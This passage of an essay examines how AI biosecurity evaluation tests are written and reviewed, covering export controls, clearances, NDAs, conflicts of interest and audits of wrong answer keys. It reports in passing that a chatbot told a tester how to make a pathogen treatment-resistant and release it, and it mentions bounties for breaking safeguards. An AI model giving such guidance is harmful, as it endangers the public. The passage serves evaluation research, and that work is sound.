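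Americans also worry about a rule that bars US persons from knowingly doing anything that "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons, anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think that getting a model to describe such a weapon as a test should not count as a violation, but that researchers could reasonably want the government to confirm this before they risk prison.

Nobody knows how many reviewers these rules have excluded. Bloomfield and colleagues describe what the law could require and do not name a test that went wrong because of it. Their best evidence of a practical problem is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among its "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules. Companies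 can also plan ahead, since both departments can issue permits that last several years and cover repeated disclosures to named people. A developer that expects to need the same Brazilian virologist for its next four models can apply once. These permits are little help to a tester who discovers in the final week that nobody on the team understands a question.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose two reforms. The departments would first publish guidance in which they specify which licences suit these tests, promise fast answers to applications and confirm that honest testing doesn't break the rule on assisting weapons development. They would then create narrow exceptions under both sets of regulations, so that approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without asking permission each time. The specialists would have to come from low-risk countries, and the organisations would have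 to screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept audits.

The exceptions would add reviewers from more countries, though perhaps not from more organisations. A company or non-profit that already tests models could easily meet such conditions, but a university virologist who has found a mistake in one answer key would struggle to. The case for keeping some controls is also stronger than the word "roadblock" suggests. If a public model gives controlled information to foreign users, its developer may be responsible for an illegal export. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this gives companies a reason to test their models carefully.

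### Eight months for a clearance

A reviewer needs a security clearance only for material that a government has classified. A company can show its own unclassified questions to anyone who signs an NDA, if export law allows it. Clearances matter when a government agency writes the test, or when reviewers need classified knowledge of past weapons programmes to judge an answer.

For people working in the defence industry, a first Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A first Secret clearance took 197 days. A tester who finds too few cleared virologists for one model will therefore not have more in time to test it, and perhaps not in time for the next model either.

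It is hard to tell whether the waits are getting shorter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* puts investigations for the higher-risk group, which includes Top Secret cases, at 60 days, down from 157. But that figure covers only the fastest 90% of cases, while the industry figure of 97 days is an average of all cases. The same difference complicates comparison with an older GAO figure, reported in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, of 206 days from start to finish in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter. GAO also cites a 2023 review that found several intelligence organisations had not recorded their processing times accurately.

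The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of the people agencies vet can start work after a preliminary check. This helps agencies fill jobs, but permission to start work does not in itself give anyone access to classified files.

Only US citizens are generally eligible for a security clearance, though agencies sometimes give a foreigner limited access for a particular purpose. This generally excludes Canadian, British and Brazilian experts, whether or not their countries belong to the Australia Group. A company that wants to handle classified material also needs its own clearance. National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a government office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a specific contract, after which investigators examine its owners, including any foreign ones. A small biosecurity group without such a contract therefore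 cannot get a clearance.

Investigators also look at an applicant's finances, drug use, travel and foreign contacts. None of these automatically disqualifies anyone, but a virologist who has spent years on outbreaks in other countries gives investigators much more to check than one who has stayed in a single American laboratory. The well-travelled virologist's mistakes may also differ the most from her colleagues'. A clearance is evidence that someone can keep a secret, but it doesn't show that their judgments are correct, and some cleared experts who examined two trailers in Iraq were wrong about their purpose.

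### What a reviewer may say afterwards

Experts who work for AI companies usually sign NDAs, and the contracts are seldom public. The New York Times reported that one AI company hired the microbiologist David Relman to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot told him how to make a notorious pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it in a large public transit system. Relman would not tell the newspaper which chatbot it was, citing a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

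The article reports no other term of any agreement. Relman also withheld the pathogen's name, but he did so for fear of inspiring an attack. His contract evidently let him outline the episode and say that he thought the safeguards the company added afterwards were insufficient. Other scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations with named chatbots, including publicly available ones. Esvelt shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, though the article does not say what his consulting contracts allow. A scientist in the Midwest asked for anonymity because he feared professional reprisal, which can keep people quiet even if they have signed no agreement.

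Because of one confidentiality clause, readers cannot find out which company made the chatbot that alarmed Relman, and other developers cannot ask him whether their own models might do the same. The article does not support the idea that every tester is under a strict gag.

NDAs can also make agreement between reviewers more informative. If two companies test similar questions and their reviewers may not talk to each other, neither panel can copy the other's answers. When both arrive at the same answer, a tester can at least rule out that one persuaded the other. This benefit is smaller if the two panels learned from the same textbooks, and it disappears if they include the same people. An NDA with the company also doesn't stop two reviewers inside it from discussing an item, so the company has to collect their answers separately.

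NDAs that forbid companies from sharing the mistakes they find can leave those mistakes in other companies' tests. Suppose three companies use tests that contain the same 100 wrong answer keys, and each company's panel has a 30% chance of noticing any one of them, independently of the others. Each company then corrects about 30. If they shared what they found, a wrong key would survive only when all three panels missed it (probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343), so each company could correct about 66. Without sharing, each test would keep about 36 mistakes that another company's panel had already found.

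A reviewer who works for two of the companies might take a correction from one to the other. She can draw on her own knowledge of biology to tell the second company that an answer key looks wrong to her. But if the first company established the correct answer with an unpublished experiment, she probably cannot mention it, so the second company has only her opinion to weigh against the question author's.

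The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) proposed two arrangements that could help. One was a forum where government, industry and biosecurity experts would share information. The other was a standard set of tests, which the government or a third party could offer and regularly update, so that developers would not each have to build their own. The proposal concerned specialised biological models rather than chatbots, but a shared chatbot test would also let corrections reach every developer. However, if every company used the same test, any wrong answer in the key that the central reviewers missed would reach all of them too, and there would be no second test to contradict it.

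Companies could keep most of the advantage of nondisclosure agreements and still share corrections if each panel recorded its answers before the panels compared them. The comparison would then show every answer key on which the panels differ, and no panel could have copied another's answers.

### Is the pool small by choice?

The estimate of 20 people assumed a question that only someone from a high-containment laboratory could judge. But thousands of ordinary biologists could check answers to many questions about dangerous viruses, because cells die in culture, samples get contaminated and reagents spoil in the same way whether the virus is deadly or harmless. The question's author could remove the name of the virus, or replace it with that of a mild relative, and send the question to this much larger group under an ordinary NDA. The select agent rules also exempt some weakened strains that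 scientists have shown to be less dangerous, so people can learn much of the relevant technique without federal approval.

On this view, the pool is small because testers classify whole tests as dangerous when only some of the questions are. The companies' statements give this view some support. When The New York Times asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the alarming conversations, all three replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found the information in the Gemini conversations to be public and harmless. If the companies are right, there seems to be little reason to restrict test questions with a similar level of detail to a few trusted people.

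However, the companies have an obvious interest in calling their products harmless, and experts have checked a test's answer key, whereas a would-be attacker can't be sure that a chatbot's answer is right. Esvelt and Anthropic also disagree on how dangerous a given answer is. Claude gave Esvelt a recipe for a rodent toxin, which he said a biologist could easily adapt for use on people. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford replied that there is an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act. If specialists can't agree on which answers are dangerous, a cautious tester will restrict some harmless ones.

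Removing names also works better for some items than for others. The bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn told The New York Times that experienced attackers often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it. Few people have lawful experience with turning a virus into a weapon, and substituting a milder virus in the question won't make an ordinary virologist competent to judge it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, compared viruses to Swiss watches that an amateur could take apart but not put back together. He was arguing that chatbots don't make novices dangerous, but his comparison also suggests that someone who has never assembled a particular virus may be a poor judge of a question about assembling it.

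The argument that the pool is small by choice therefore holds for questions about general laboratory skill, but it is weak for questions about weaponisation or the peculiarities of particular viruses. No developer has published how many of its withheld questions are of each kind. A tester could easily find out by asking a specialist to sort them, and could then send the ordinary ones to a wider group. The few people with rare experience could then spend their time on the questions that need it.

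Developers have shown that they can vet strangers. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI offers a $50,000 bounty to approved applicants who can break its biological safeguards. A company could offer a similar reward for finding mistakes in its answer keys, at least on the less dangerous items.

### Governments as employers of reviewers

A government can assemble reviewers whom a single company could not. It can give its own staff security clearances, keep paying them between product launches, and let them see tests from several developers. If its agreements with those developers allow it, a government team can also notice when two companies have made the same mistake.

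In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this kind of testing. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a think-tank report, recommends that CAISI lead the testing of biological design tools, supported by a taskforce of several federal agencies and allied countries' AI safety institutes. The report also warns that the administration's proposed budget cuts would threaten the government's expertise. According to The New York Times, several leading biosecurity experts, including the top scientist on the National Security Council, left the executive branch in 2025 and had not been replaced by the spring of 2026, and requests for biodefence money had fallen by nearly half. A White House official told the newspaper that staff at the council and several agencies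 were still working on biodefence.

Britain has taken the opposite approach with its AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in the autumn of 2026. The lab will try to prevent AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but it will also use AI to study diseases and find medicines and vaccines, so only part of its money will go to testing. Hindustan Times reports that Google DeepMind has agreed to work closely with the lab and plans to offer access to its Gemini and scientific models. If OpenAI and Anthropic give everything they have promised, they will provide twice as much money as the government. A scientist at the lab who reviews the two companies' tests would then be independent of their management but still partly funded by them.

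The lab would still be useful to American testers. Britain belongs to the Australia Group, so American companies should be able to show British scientists many EAR-controlled questions without a licence, and an exception also covers foreign government bodies working on biodefence. ITAR material would need authorisation as before. The lab could also bring together British specialists who would never get an American clearance.

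Expertise on a rare virus takes years of practice, so more money cannot quickly increase the number of people who can check a difficult item. If the lab hires reviewers from universities, companies and groups such as SecureBio, it will give them better conditions and perhaps more independence, but the total number will not grow until the lab has trained new ones.

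## Who wrote and reviewed the biosecurity tests now in use

SecureBio has two tests of what models know about dangerous microbes, the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The virology test came out in 2025 and covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Human experts reportedly average about 21 or 22% on it and 31% on the pathogen test.

### What a score of 22% says about the key

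The scoring rule can explain much of why specialists disagree with the answer key on nearly four items in five, though extremely hard items or a faulty key could also contribute. On the virology test, an item can contain several statements, and the examinee gets the point only for judging all of them correctly. The yeast question could take this form too, with five statements such as "the meter reads too low in a cloudy sample" and "yeast cells burst when diluted." Someone who judged four of the five correctly would score zero.

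If an expert judges each statement correctly 74% of the time and her errors are independent, she gets all five statements in an item right 22% of the time (0.74⁵ = 0.22). An average of 22% would correspond to 68% accuracy per statement if items had four statements, and 86% if they had ten. If the pathogen test follows the same rule with five statements, its 31% corresponds to 79% accuracy per statement.

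Real experts' mistakes probably cluster, because someone who has done the procedure will tend to get every statement in the item right. This somewhat changes the conversion from item scores to accuracy per statement. An expert who knows a tenth of the items perfectly, and gets about 67% of the statements in the rest right, also scores 22%, with an overall accuracy of 70% per statement.

Under the exact-match rule, one wrong statement in the key also spoils the whole item. If a tenth of the statements in a key are wrong, independently of one another, 41% of five-statement items contain at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵). If the experts are right about 80% of statements, they match the key when both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). They therefore match it on 74% of statements and again score 22% (0.74⁵). Experts who are right about 74% of statements would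 get the same score with a flawless key, so the low score neither confirms nor refutes the key.

Model scores put a loose upper limit on random errors in the answer key. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the virology test, so such errors can affect at most about 41% of the items, and probably far fewer, because the model must have made some mistakes of its own. This limit doesn't apply to mistakes that the model shares with the question writers.

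A tester would learn more from the experts' wrong answers than from their average score. If the wrong answers to an item are all different, the item is probably just hard. If most of the experts give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may be wrong or the experts may share a misconception, so someone should recheck the key.

An unfamiliar way of working can also lower experts' scores. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets three tasks for AI agents, which are models that can run software and search the web. The tasks involve designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot. Biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience had up to five hours per task and averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20, even with partial credit. Some made programming errors. Liu and colleagues suspect that the format held others back, because a biologist would normally design DNA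 fragments with a dedicated tool instead of writing a script.

### How four teams checked their items

ABC-Bench and SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, are two of four tests from 2026 whose authors describe at least part of how they checked them. Fifteen anonymous specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review and receive consensus approval. BioTIER has no conventional answer key and relies instead on the reviewers' judgement of which topics are too dangerous to discuss. Seven of its nine authors, all at SecureBio, "wrote, reviewed, edited and approved" prompts.

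Reviewers who keep only the prompts they all agree on will always agree on the final set, so that agreement is uninformative. It would be more useful to know how often they disagreed in the first round and how many prompts they rewrote or dropped. Marshall and colleagues report about 96% agreement, but that figure is for three language models that judged whether a response counted as a refusal.

One of BioTIER's results depends heavily on how strictly its reviewers classified the prompts. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one of the themes that SecureBio puts in its highest risk class, and even the four most cautious models answered up to 83% of them. Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot in the models, and they may well be right, but the same result would appear if SecureBio's reviewers were stricter about that theme than everyone else. SecureBio developed the risk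 categories with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and experts at MIT, among others, which makes that less likely. An outside biologist can't tell which explanation is correct, because SecureBio has withheld the name of the theme for safety.

The third test, *BioSecBench-Refusal*, also concerns refusal. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) had 14 specialists write its 107 tasks, then reviewed the tasks internally for technical accuracy and suitability. In 46 of the tasks, an attached file, such as a protein sequence, contains a hidden hazard that the model should notice. The other 61 resemble legitimate research, and each cites a published study in which the task would have been relevant.

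The citation gives the legitimate tasks some outside support, since a journal accepted similar work. The tasks with hidden hazards are fictional, so they depend on the team's own judgement. In one version of the test, the model must also name the kind of risk, and it passes if it names at least one kind that a human reviewer assigned. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that a test of refusal has no single correct answer.

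ABC-Bench relies less on reviewers because a program checks each answer against fixed criteria, such as whether the DNA fragments would join into the intended sequence. Liu and colleagues also tried one of the three tasks in a laboratory, where an OpenAI model wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot. In all three attempts, the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequence.

The experiment is better evidence than another reviewer's opinion, because whether DNA assembles doesn't depend on what reviewers believe. However, it did not directly test the scoring program's criteria, which people chose. It also used a different robot model from the one in the test, and the AI model could correct its script until it ran without errors. The experiment shows that an AI model can do the job in practice, but not that the scoring program would mark every good script as good.

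*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) made the most use of outsiders, although it tests bioengineering and has no biosecurity purpose. Twenty-two research groups in North America, Europe and Asia contributed 608 items, 380 of them multiple-choice questions. The group that wrote each item reviewed it, and a central team then checked it.

After testing 21 models, Ye and colleagues took the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly. They mixed the 40 questions and sent them to experts in other groups without revealing which were which. The experts' 231 votes favored keeping 19 questions, revising 19 and removing two, although all 40 had already passed both earlier reviews.

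Of the 20 hardest questions, 16 needed some change. The experts often blamed ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer. Other experts found that five of the 20 easiest also needed revision, even though the authors' group, the central team and all 21 models had agreed on the answers. A revision can be a matter of wording, so these revisions don't show that all five answer keys were wrong.

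The 40 questions came from the two extremes, so 21 out of 40 isn't an error rate for the whole test. The result still shows that review by colleagues, even with a central check, can pass many items that experts elsewhere would not accept. It also suggests that very low scores are a good way to find faulty items. A biosecurity tester could copy this procedure with only a few trusted outsiders, since they would need to see only a small part of the test.

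| Test | Who wrote the items | Who checked them | Outside checkers | Agreement among reviewers | Funders and employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues | 15 anonymous specialists and SecureBio staff | Experts, in three rounds | None named for individual prompts | Consensus required, no first-round figure | Sentinel Bio, Coefficient Giving and unnamed AI firms |
| BioSecBench-Refusal, Wintermute and colleagues | 14 specialists | The team itself | None described | No figure | American Wetware and LatchBio, no funder named |
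| ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues | SecureBio and Active Site staff | A program scores answers, and the team tried one task in the laboratory | None described | No figure | Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other collaborators |
| BioEVAL, Ye and colleagues | 22 research groups | The authors' group and a central team, then other groups for 40 questions | Yes, for those 40 | 78% of votes to keep the easiest questions, 36% to keep the hardest | Universities and research institutes |

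Outsiders had limited power even in BioEVAL, because the coordinating team made the final decisions about answer keys. Ye and colleagues list this as a limitation of the test and want a standing panel from several institutions to settle contested items in future.

BioEVAL gives a reason for caution about using language models in place of the missing outside reviewers. A vote over the answers of the three most accurate models scored 90%, the same as the best model alone. The best models tended to get the same questions wrong, so voting corrected few errors.

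### Counting names

The author lists of these papers show how small the field is. The virology test, BioTIER, ABC-Bench, BioSecBench-Refusal and WMDP, an older public test of hazardous knowledge, have 87 authors in total. Nine of them appear on more than one list, a small share partly because WMDP alone has 57 authors. The overlap is greatest among the specialist biology tests. Seven of the virology test's nine authors also co-wrote at least one of the other four. An eighth, Karam Elabd, helped Liu and colleagues with their human comparison group.

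Seth Donoughe of SecureBio is an author of three of the five tests and of the STREAM reporting standard. Harmon Bhasin appears under SecureBio on ABC-Bench and under LatchBio on BioSecBench-Refusal. Some experts whom newspapers consult about these dangers also write the tests. Kevin Esvelt is an author of WMDP, and BioSecBench-Refusal lists Jens H. Kuhn, presumably the bioweapons expert who spoke to The New York Times. None of BioEVAL's more than sixty authors is among the 87.

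Author lists are a rough guide to who wrote and reviewed the tests. They include people who wrote software and never saw a test question, and they leave out BioTIER's anonymous specialists, some of whom may have worked on the other tests. Anonymity protects those specialists from unwelcome attention, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for overlap.

The overlap shows that the field is small and is no evidence of bad faith, since someone who has written one good virology test is the natural person to ask for the next. But it does affect how much evidence several tests provide together. If the same people wrote two tests, both may be based on the same mistaken idea of what is difficult or dangerous. In that case, matching results give a developer less reassurance about a model than they would if different people had written each test.

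### Ties between reviewers, authors and developers

A reviewer may have reasons to approve an item that have nothing to do with biology. The most obvious is that she works for the organisation that wrote the test, so rejecting many items delays her employer's project. The seven SecureBio authors who both wrote and approved BioTIER prompts were in this position, as are the staff of any small organisation that makes tests.

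A shared funder is a weaker tie than a shared employer. Sentinel Bio helped fund both BioTIER and ABC-Bench, so a SecureBio employee who reviewed either test would share both an employer and a funder with its authors. If SecureBio recruited a reviewer from another organisation, Sentinel Bio might fund that organisation too. A funder of biosecurity work presumably wants sound tests, so the main risk is that everyone it supports shares its view of which threats matter.

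Contracts with the tested developer create a more direct interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways outside evaluators usually get access to a model. The developer either grants access voluntarily or commissions and pays the evaluators, and the second arrangement can create a conflict of interest. The developer controls the terms in both cases.

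Marshall and colleagues disclose that several AI firms helped to cover BioTIER's development costs, and they declare no conflict of interest. They don't name the firms, so a reader can't tell whether any of them developed models that did well on the test. They state that the funders had no part in choosing the prompts or analysing the results and did not see the manuscript before submission.

The results don't look biased in anyone's favour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of dangerous prompts (96.4%) but also answered the smallest share of harmless ones (76.3%). A fuller declaration would still have been better, because readers shouldn't have to work out from the results whether a payment mattered.

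Reluctance to fault a colleague is the hardest of these to see, because it leaves no contract or payment record. Rejecting an item wastes a colleague's work, and in a field this small that colleague may soon review the reviewer's own items. A reviewer may also check less carefully when she knows and trusts the author. Nobody has measured how often this happens with biology tests. BioEVAL's experts probably felt less of this pressure, since they judged a shuffled list of questions mostly from other groups.

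### Recusal when replacements are scarce

American states have begun to regulate evaluators, but so far the rules apply to organisations. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that lets an organisation be officially designated as a verifier if it shows expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require developers to use one. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly audit by independent professionals, and a bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months. None of these measures settles whether an employee of an approved organisation may review an item that a former colleague wrote.

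Testers could borrow conflict-of-interest rules from research funders, which commonly make a reviewer stand aside if she works with an applicant or has recently published with one. For test items, the rules would bar people from reviewing an item if they wrote it, share an employer with its author, have published with the author in the past three years, or have a current contract with the developer being tested.

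Each of these rules is reasonable, but together they would exclude a great many reviewers. The rule on joint publications alone would have prevented Liu and colleagues from choosing any of the 87 people on the five author lists to review ABC-Bench. Donoughe had published with everyone on the virology test and BioTIER, Andrew Liu with everyone on WMDP, and Bhasin with everyone on BioSecBench-Refusal. Shortening the period to two years would readmit most of WMDP's authors, but many of them are computer scientists.

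The pool outside these lists is not large either. By the previous section's rough estimate, about 30 Americans have the right experience for a question about one dangerous virus and could lawfully see it. If strict conflict-of-interest rules excluded two-thirds of them, about ten people would remain to review the questions, grade the answers and sit the test for comparison.

A strict rule can also make the review worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialist notices 70% of wrong answer keys but reports only 80% of those out of loyalty to the author, so she flags 56%. A less experienced biologist with no ties notices 40% and reports them all. Replacing her with him would reduce the number of errors caught unless she kept quiet about more than 43% of what she noticed. If the two work separately and miss errors independently, together they flag 1 − (0.44 × 0.60) = 74%. A tester will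 usually do better to keep the specialist and add the outsider, unless she is badly compromised.

A milder rule would bar reviewers only from items they wrote themselves. If five specialists each wrote 20 of a test's 100 items, this rule would leave four of them to review each item, while barring all item writers would leave none. To deal with shared employers, the tester could require at least one reviewer from another organisation for each item, or for a sample of items if outsiders are scarce. For example, SecureBio and American Wetware could check each other's items, with Bhasin reviewing neither set.

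A financial conflict of interest needs a different remedy, because a paid reviewer still has it when she moves on to the next item. Kalkar and colleagues look for ways to separate the people who pay for an evaluation from the people who carry it out, without making taxpayers pay. A common fund could do this for item reviewers too. Developers would pay into it, and someone else would choose the reviewers. This would at least not shrink the pool, since the same specialists could keep working and be paid by the fund.

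### What STREAM asks developers to report

Where a tester can't avoid a conflict of interest, disclosing it lets readers take it into account. STREAM is the most detailed guide to what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Two of its eight authors work at SecureBio, so people who build these tests helped decide what developers should report about them. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poor test.

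Under STREAM, a developer should explain how it created the answer key's grading criteria and controlled their quality. If people graded the answers, the developer should describe who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a language model did the grading, the developer should name the model, explain the process and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models. For a human comparison group, the developer should explain how it recruited the members and got them to do their best, and how their test differed from the model's.

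High agreement between graders would show that the grading is consistent, but it is only weak support for the answer key, because graders work from that key. Suppose the rubric for the yeast question wrongly gives the point for blaming the pipette. Two careful graders will agree perfectly, giving the point to the same wrong answers. Their agreement would be evidence about the key only if they could also object to the rubric and neither did.

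Reviewers' agreement on an answer is better evidence when they have not seen the key, but in STREAM's summary checklist, developers are asked to report an agreement figure for graders, not reviewers. A developer could apparently meet the quality-control criterion by writing that two experts reviewed every item, without mentioning that both worked for the question writer's employer and could see the answer.

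The developer could close most of this gap by reporting how many reviewers answered each item blind, how many items they first disagreed on, how many items it then changed or dropped, and how many reviewers had no tie to the authors or the company. It could publish these figures even if every test item is secret, because an attacker could learn nothing about a pathogen from them.

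## Two published tests that outsiders checked again

Anyone can recheck the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its rules ban questions about weapons of mass destruction, so secrecy never limited who could write or review it. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. Even so, outsiders who rechecked the chemistry and biology answers disputed more than a quarter of them.

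### Five minutes a question

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe the original review in *Humanity's Last Exam*. An author submitted a question, an answer and a written explanation, and several language models then tried to answer the question. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed, while a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right by luck. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions.

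Human reviewers with a graduate degree in the field then scored each question for difficulty, originality and clear wording, and told the question's author how to improve it. Each question received one to three reviews, which the organisers expected to take three to five minutes. Reviewers had to consider whether the answer was plausible, but they did not have to confirm it if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. In a second round, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers picked the final questions, with access to the earlier reviewers' comments.

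An approval therefore meant mainly that a question was hard and well formed. Even approval by three qualified experts was not good evidence that the answer was correct. If a five-minute look catches one wrong answer key in ten, three independent reviewers would all pass 73% of the wrong keys (0.9³). The reviewers may never have checked many of the answers that outsiders later found to be wrong, so those errors may not reflect shared blind spots.

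Phan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They offered rewards for errors reported after the release and had auditors solve samples of the questions in full.

### What the outsiders found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, it covered the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. FutureHouse used its own literature-search program, Crow, together with independent specialists, and found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers (plus or minus 3.7 percentage points), or about 93 questions. Research supported about 50% of the answers, and the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

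One disputed question asked how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour. The auditors read the American pharmacy standard as allowing one hour for vials but requiring immediate use for ampoules, and an independent expert agreed. The auditors suspected the mistake came from a misleading slide in an online presentation, which also led AI research tools to answer "one hour". A reviewer who found the same slide when looking up the answer would have approved the key, and a model that relied on the slide would have been marked correct.

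Another question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it, and theory predicts that it would be a solid. The auditors also found papers on the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, that didn't count oganesson as part of terrestrial matter. An author looking for a question that models fail has an incentive to write trick questions like this one.

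FutureHouse had an interest in the result too, because a tool that answers from published research loses points whenever the answer key conflicts with that research. But outsiders can look up the conflicting papers themselves. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of the questions.

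### Why the estimates differ

The test's organisers responded with lower figures. The *Nature* version of their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports expert disagreement of 15.4% for the whole public test and about 18% for a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure for that subset rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count against a question.

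| Who checked | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research directly contradicted the answer | 29% |
| The organisers | A sample from all subjects | A dispute upheld after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| The organisers | A biology, chemistry and health subset | A dispute upheld after several reviews and the author's reply | about 18% |
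| The organisers | The same subset | One expert dissented | 25% |

The gap between 18% and 25% comes from the rule for counting objections. If every question in the 18% was also in the 25%, reviewers and authors together overturned 28% of the objections (7 in every 25). Some of these objections were mistaken, and the organisers describe cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. A lone dissenter can be wrong because they don't know of a source, so an audit that counts every dissent as an error will overstate the number of errors.

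An audit that lets authors reply may understate the error rate. Authors know their own questions best, but they also have a reason to defend them. They received co-authorship of the paper for accepted questions, and prizes of $500 or $5,000 for the best 550. An outside reviewer who isn't quite sure may give way to a confident author who has done the experiment, and the organisers' figures don't show how many of the overturned objections ended that way. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the organisers' estimate of 18%, which is still high enough to affect close comparisons between models.

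Part of the remaining gap between 25% and 29% may come from the choice of questions, since the organisers' subset included health. The two groups also used different criteria. FutureHouse asked whether published research contradicted an answer. The organisers told their reviewers that some multiple-choice questions required only the most plausible option, so an answer could pass without being strictly true.

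It is also unclear who did the organisers' own audits. The preprint describes two rounds of 300 questions each, with expert reviewers from leading American research universities. The *Nature* version describes two rounds of 200 questions each and reports that the organisers recruited students from top American universities. Both versions give a figure of 15.4% and call it expert disagreement. The discrepancy matters because students and senior specialists may miss quite different things.

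### A third group checks all 2,500

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), all at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, rechecked the whole test in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately. Language models made eight attempts at each question, and Alibaba's experts weighed the results. In total, 668 questions passed without changes.

For questions that looked repairable, two outside teams each independently proposed a correction, and the internal experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. Zhai and colleagues marked the other 689 as uncertain because the available evidence or expertise couldn't settle them.

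Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but some of the other 73% had a correct answer and only a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most of the answers that didn't pass were uncertain rather than shown to be wrong.

Results were clearer in biology and medicine, where more than 92% of the questions that didn't pass were soundly posed, but 38% had a wrong answer. If questions in these fields failed to pass at the overall rate of 73%, about 28% of all their answers were wrong (0.73 × 0.38), which is close to FutureHouse's 29%. Zhai and colleagues knew of the FutureHouse audit, which they cite.

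The models they tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revisions, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had changed. Such gains would be expected if the original keys had marked correct answers wrong. But models had also helped to identify doubtful questions and suggest repairs, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. Another reason for caution is that Alibaba's own models were among those tested, although its Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained less on the full test (about 8 points) than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (about 10).

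### A filter that collects wrong keys

These error rates can't be applied to biosecurity tests, because the exam kept only questions that models failed. A question with a wrong answer key was more likely to be kept, since a model that answered it correctly was marked wrong.

Suppose that each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question, that 5% had wrong keys, and that no model gave the same wrong answer as the key. All 3,500 questions with wrong keys would pass and make up 27% of the 13,000 that went to human review. The real figures must differ, since authors could revise a question and try again, but a low error rate can become a high one before any reviewer sees the questions.

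The filter has the opposite effect on mistakes that models have learned from biologists. If an author wrongly blames the pipette in the yeast question and a model gives the same answer, that answer matches the key and the filter removes the question. Humanity's Last Exam should therefore contain many slips and eccentric answers, but relatively few misconceptions that experts and models share. A biosecurity test without this filter could have far fewer wrong keys overall, yet more of them could be errors that a panel of similar experts would miss.

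Published research can also be wrong. The exam's question writers could draw on their own experiments, including unpublished ones, and a correct answer from such work may contradict an older paper. If the literature was wrong in one in five of the conflicts FutureHouse found, the share of wrong keys among the 321 questions would fall from 29% to about 23%. Some answers that the literature supported could be wrong too, because an auditor who relies on the same mistaken paper as the question writer will approve the mistake.

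This limits how much a literature search could help with withheld virology items, many of which test bench skills that people seldom write down. An auditor might find nothing published that supports or contradicts the answer, and would then have to ask someone who has done the procedure.

### When the answer is right but the question is bad

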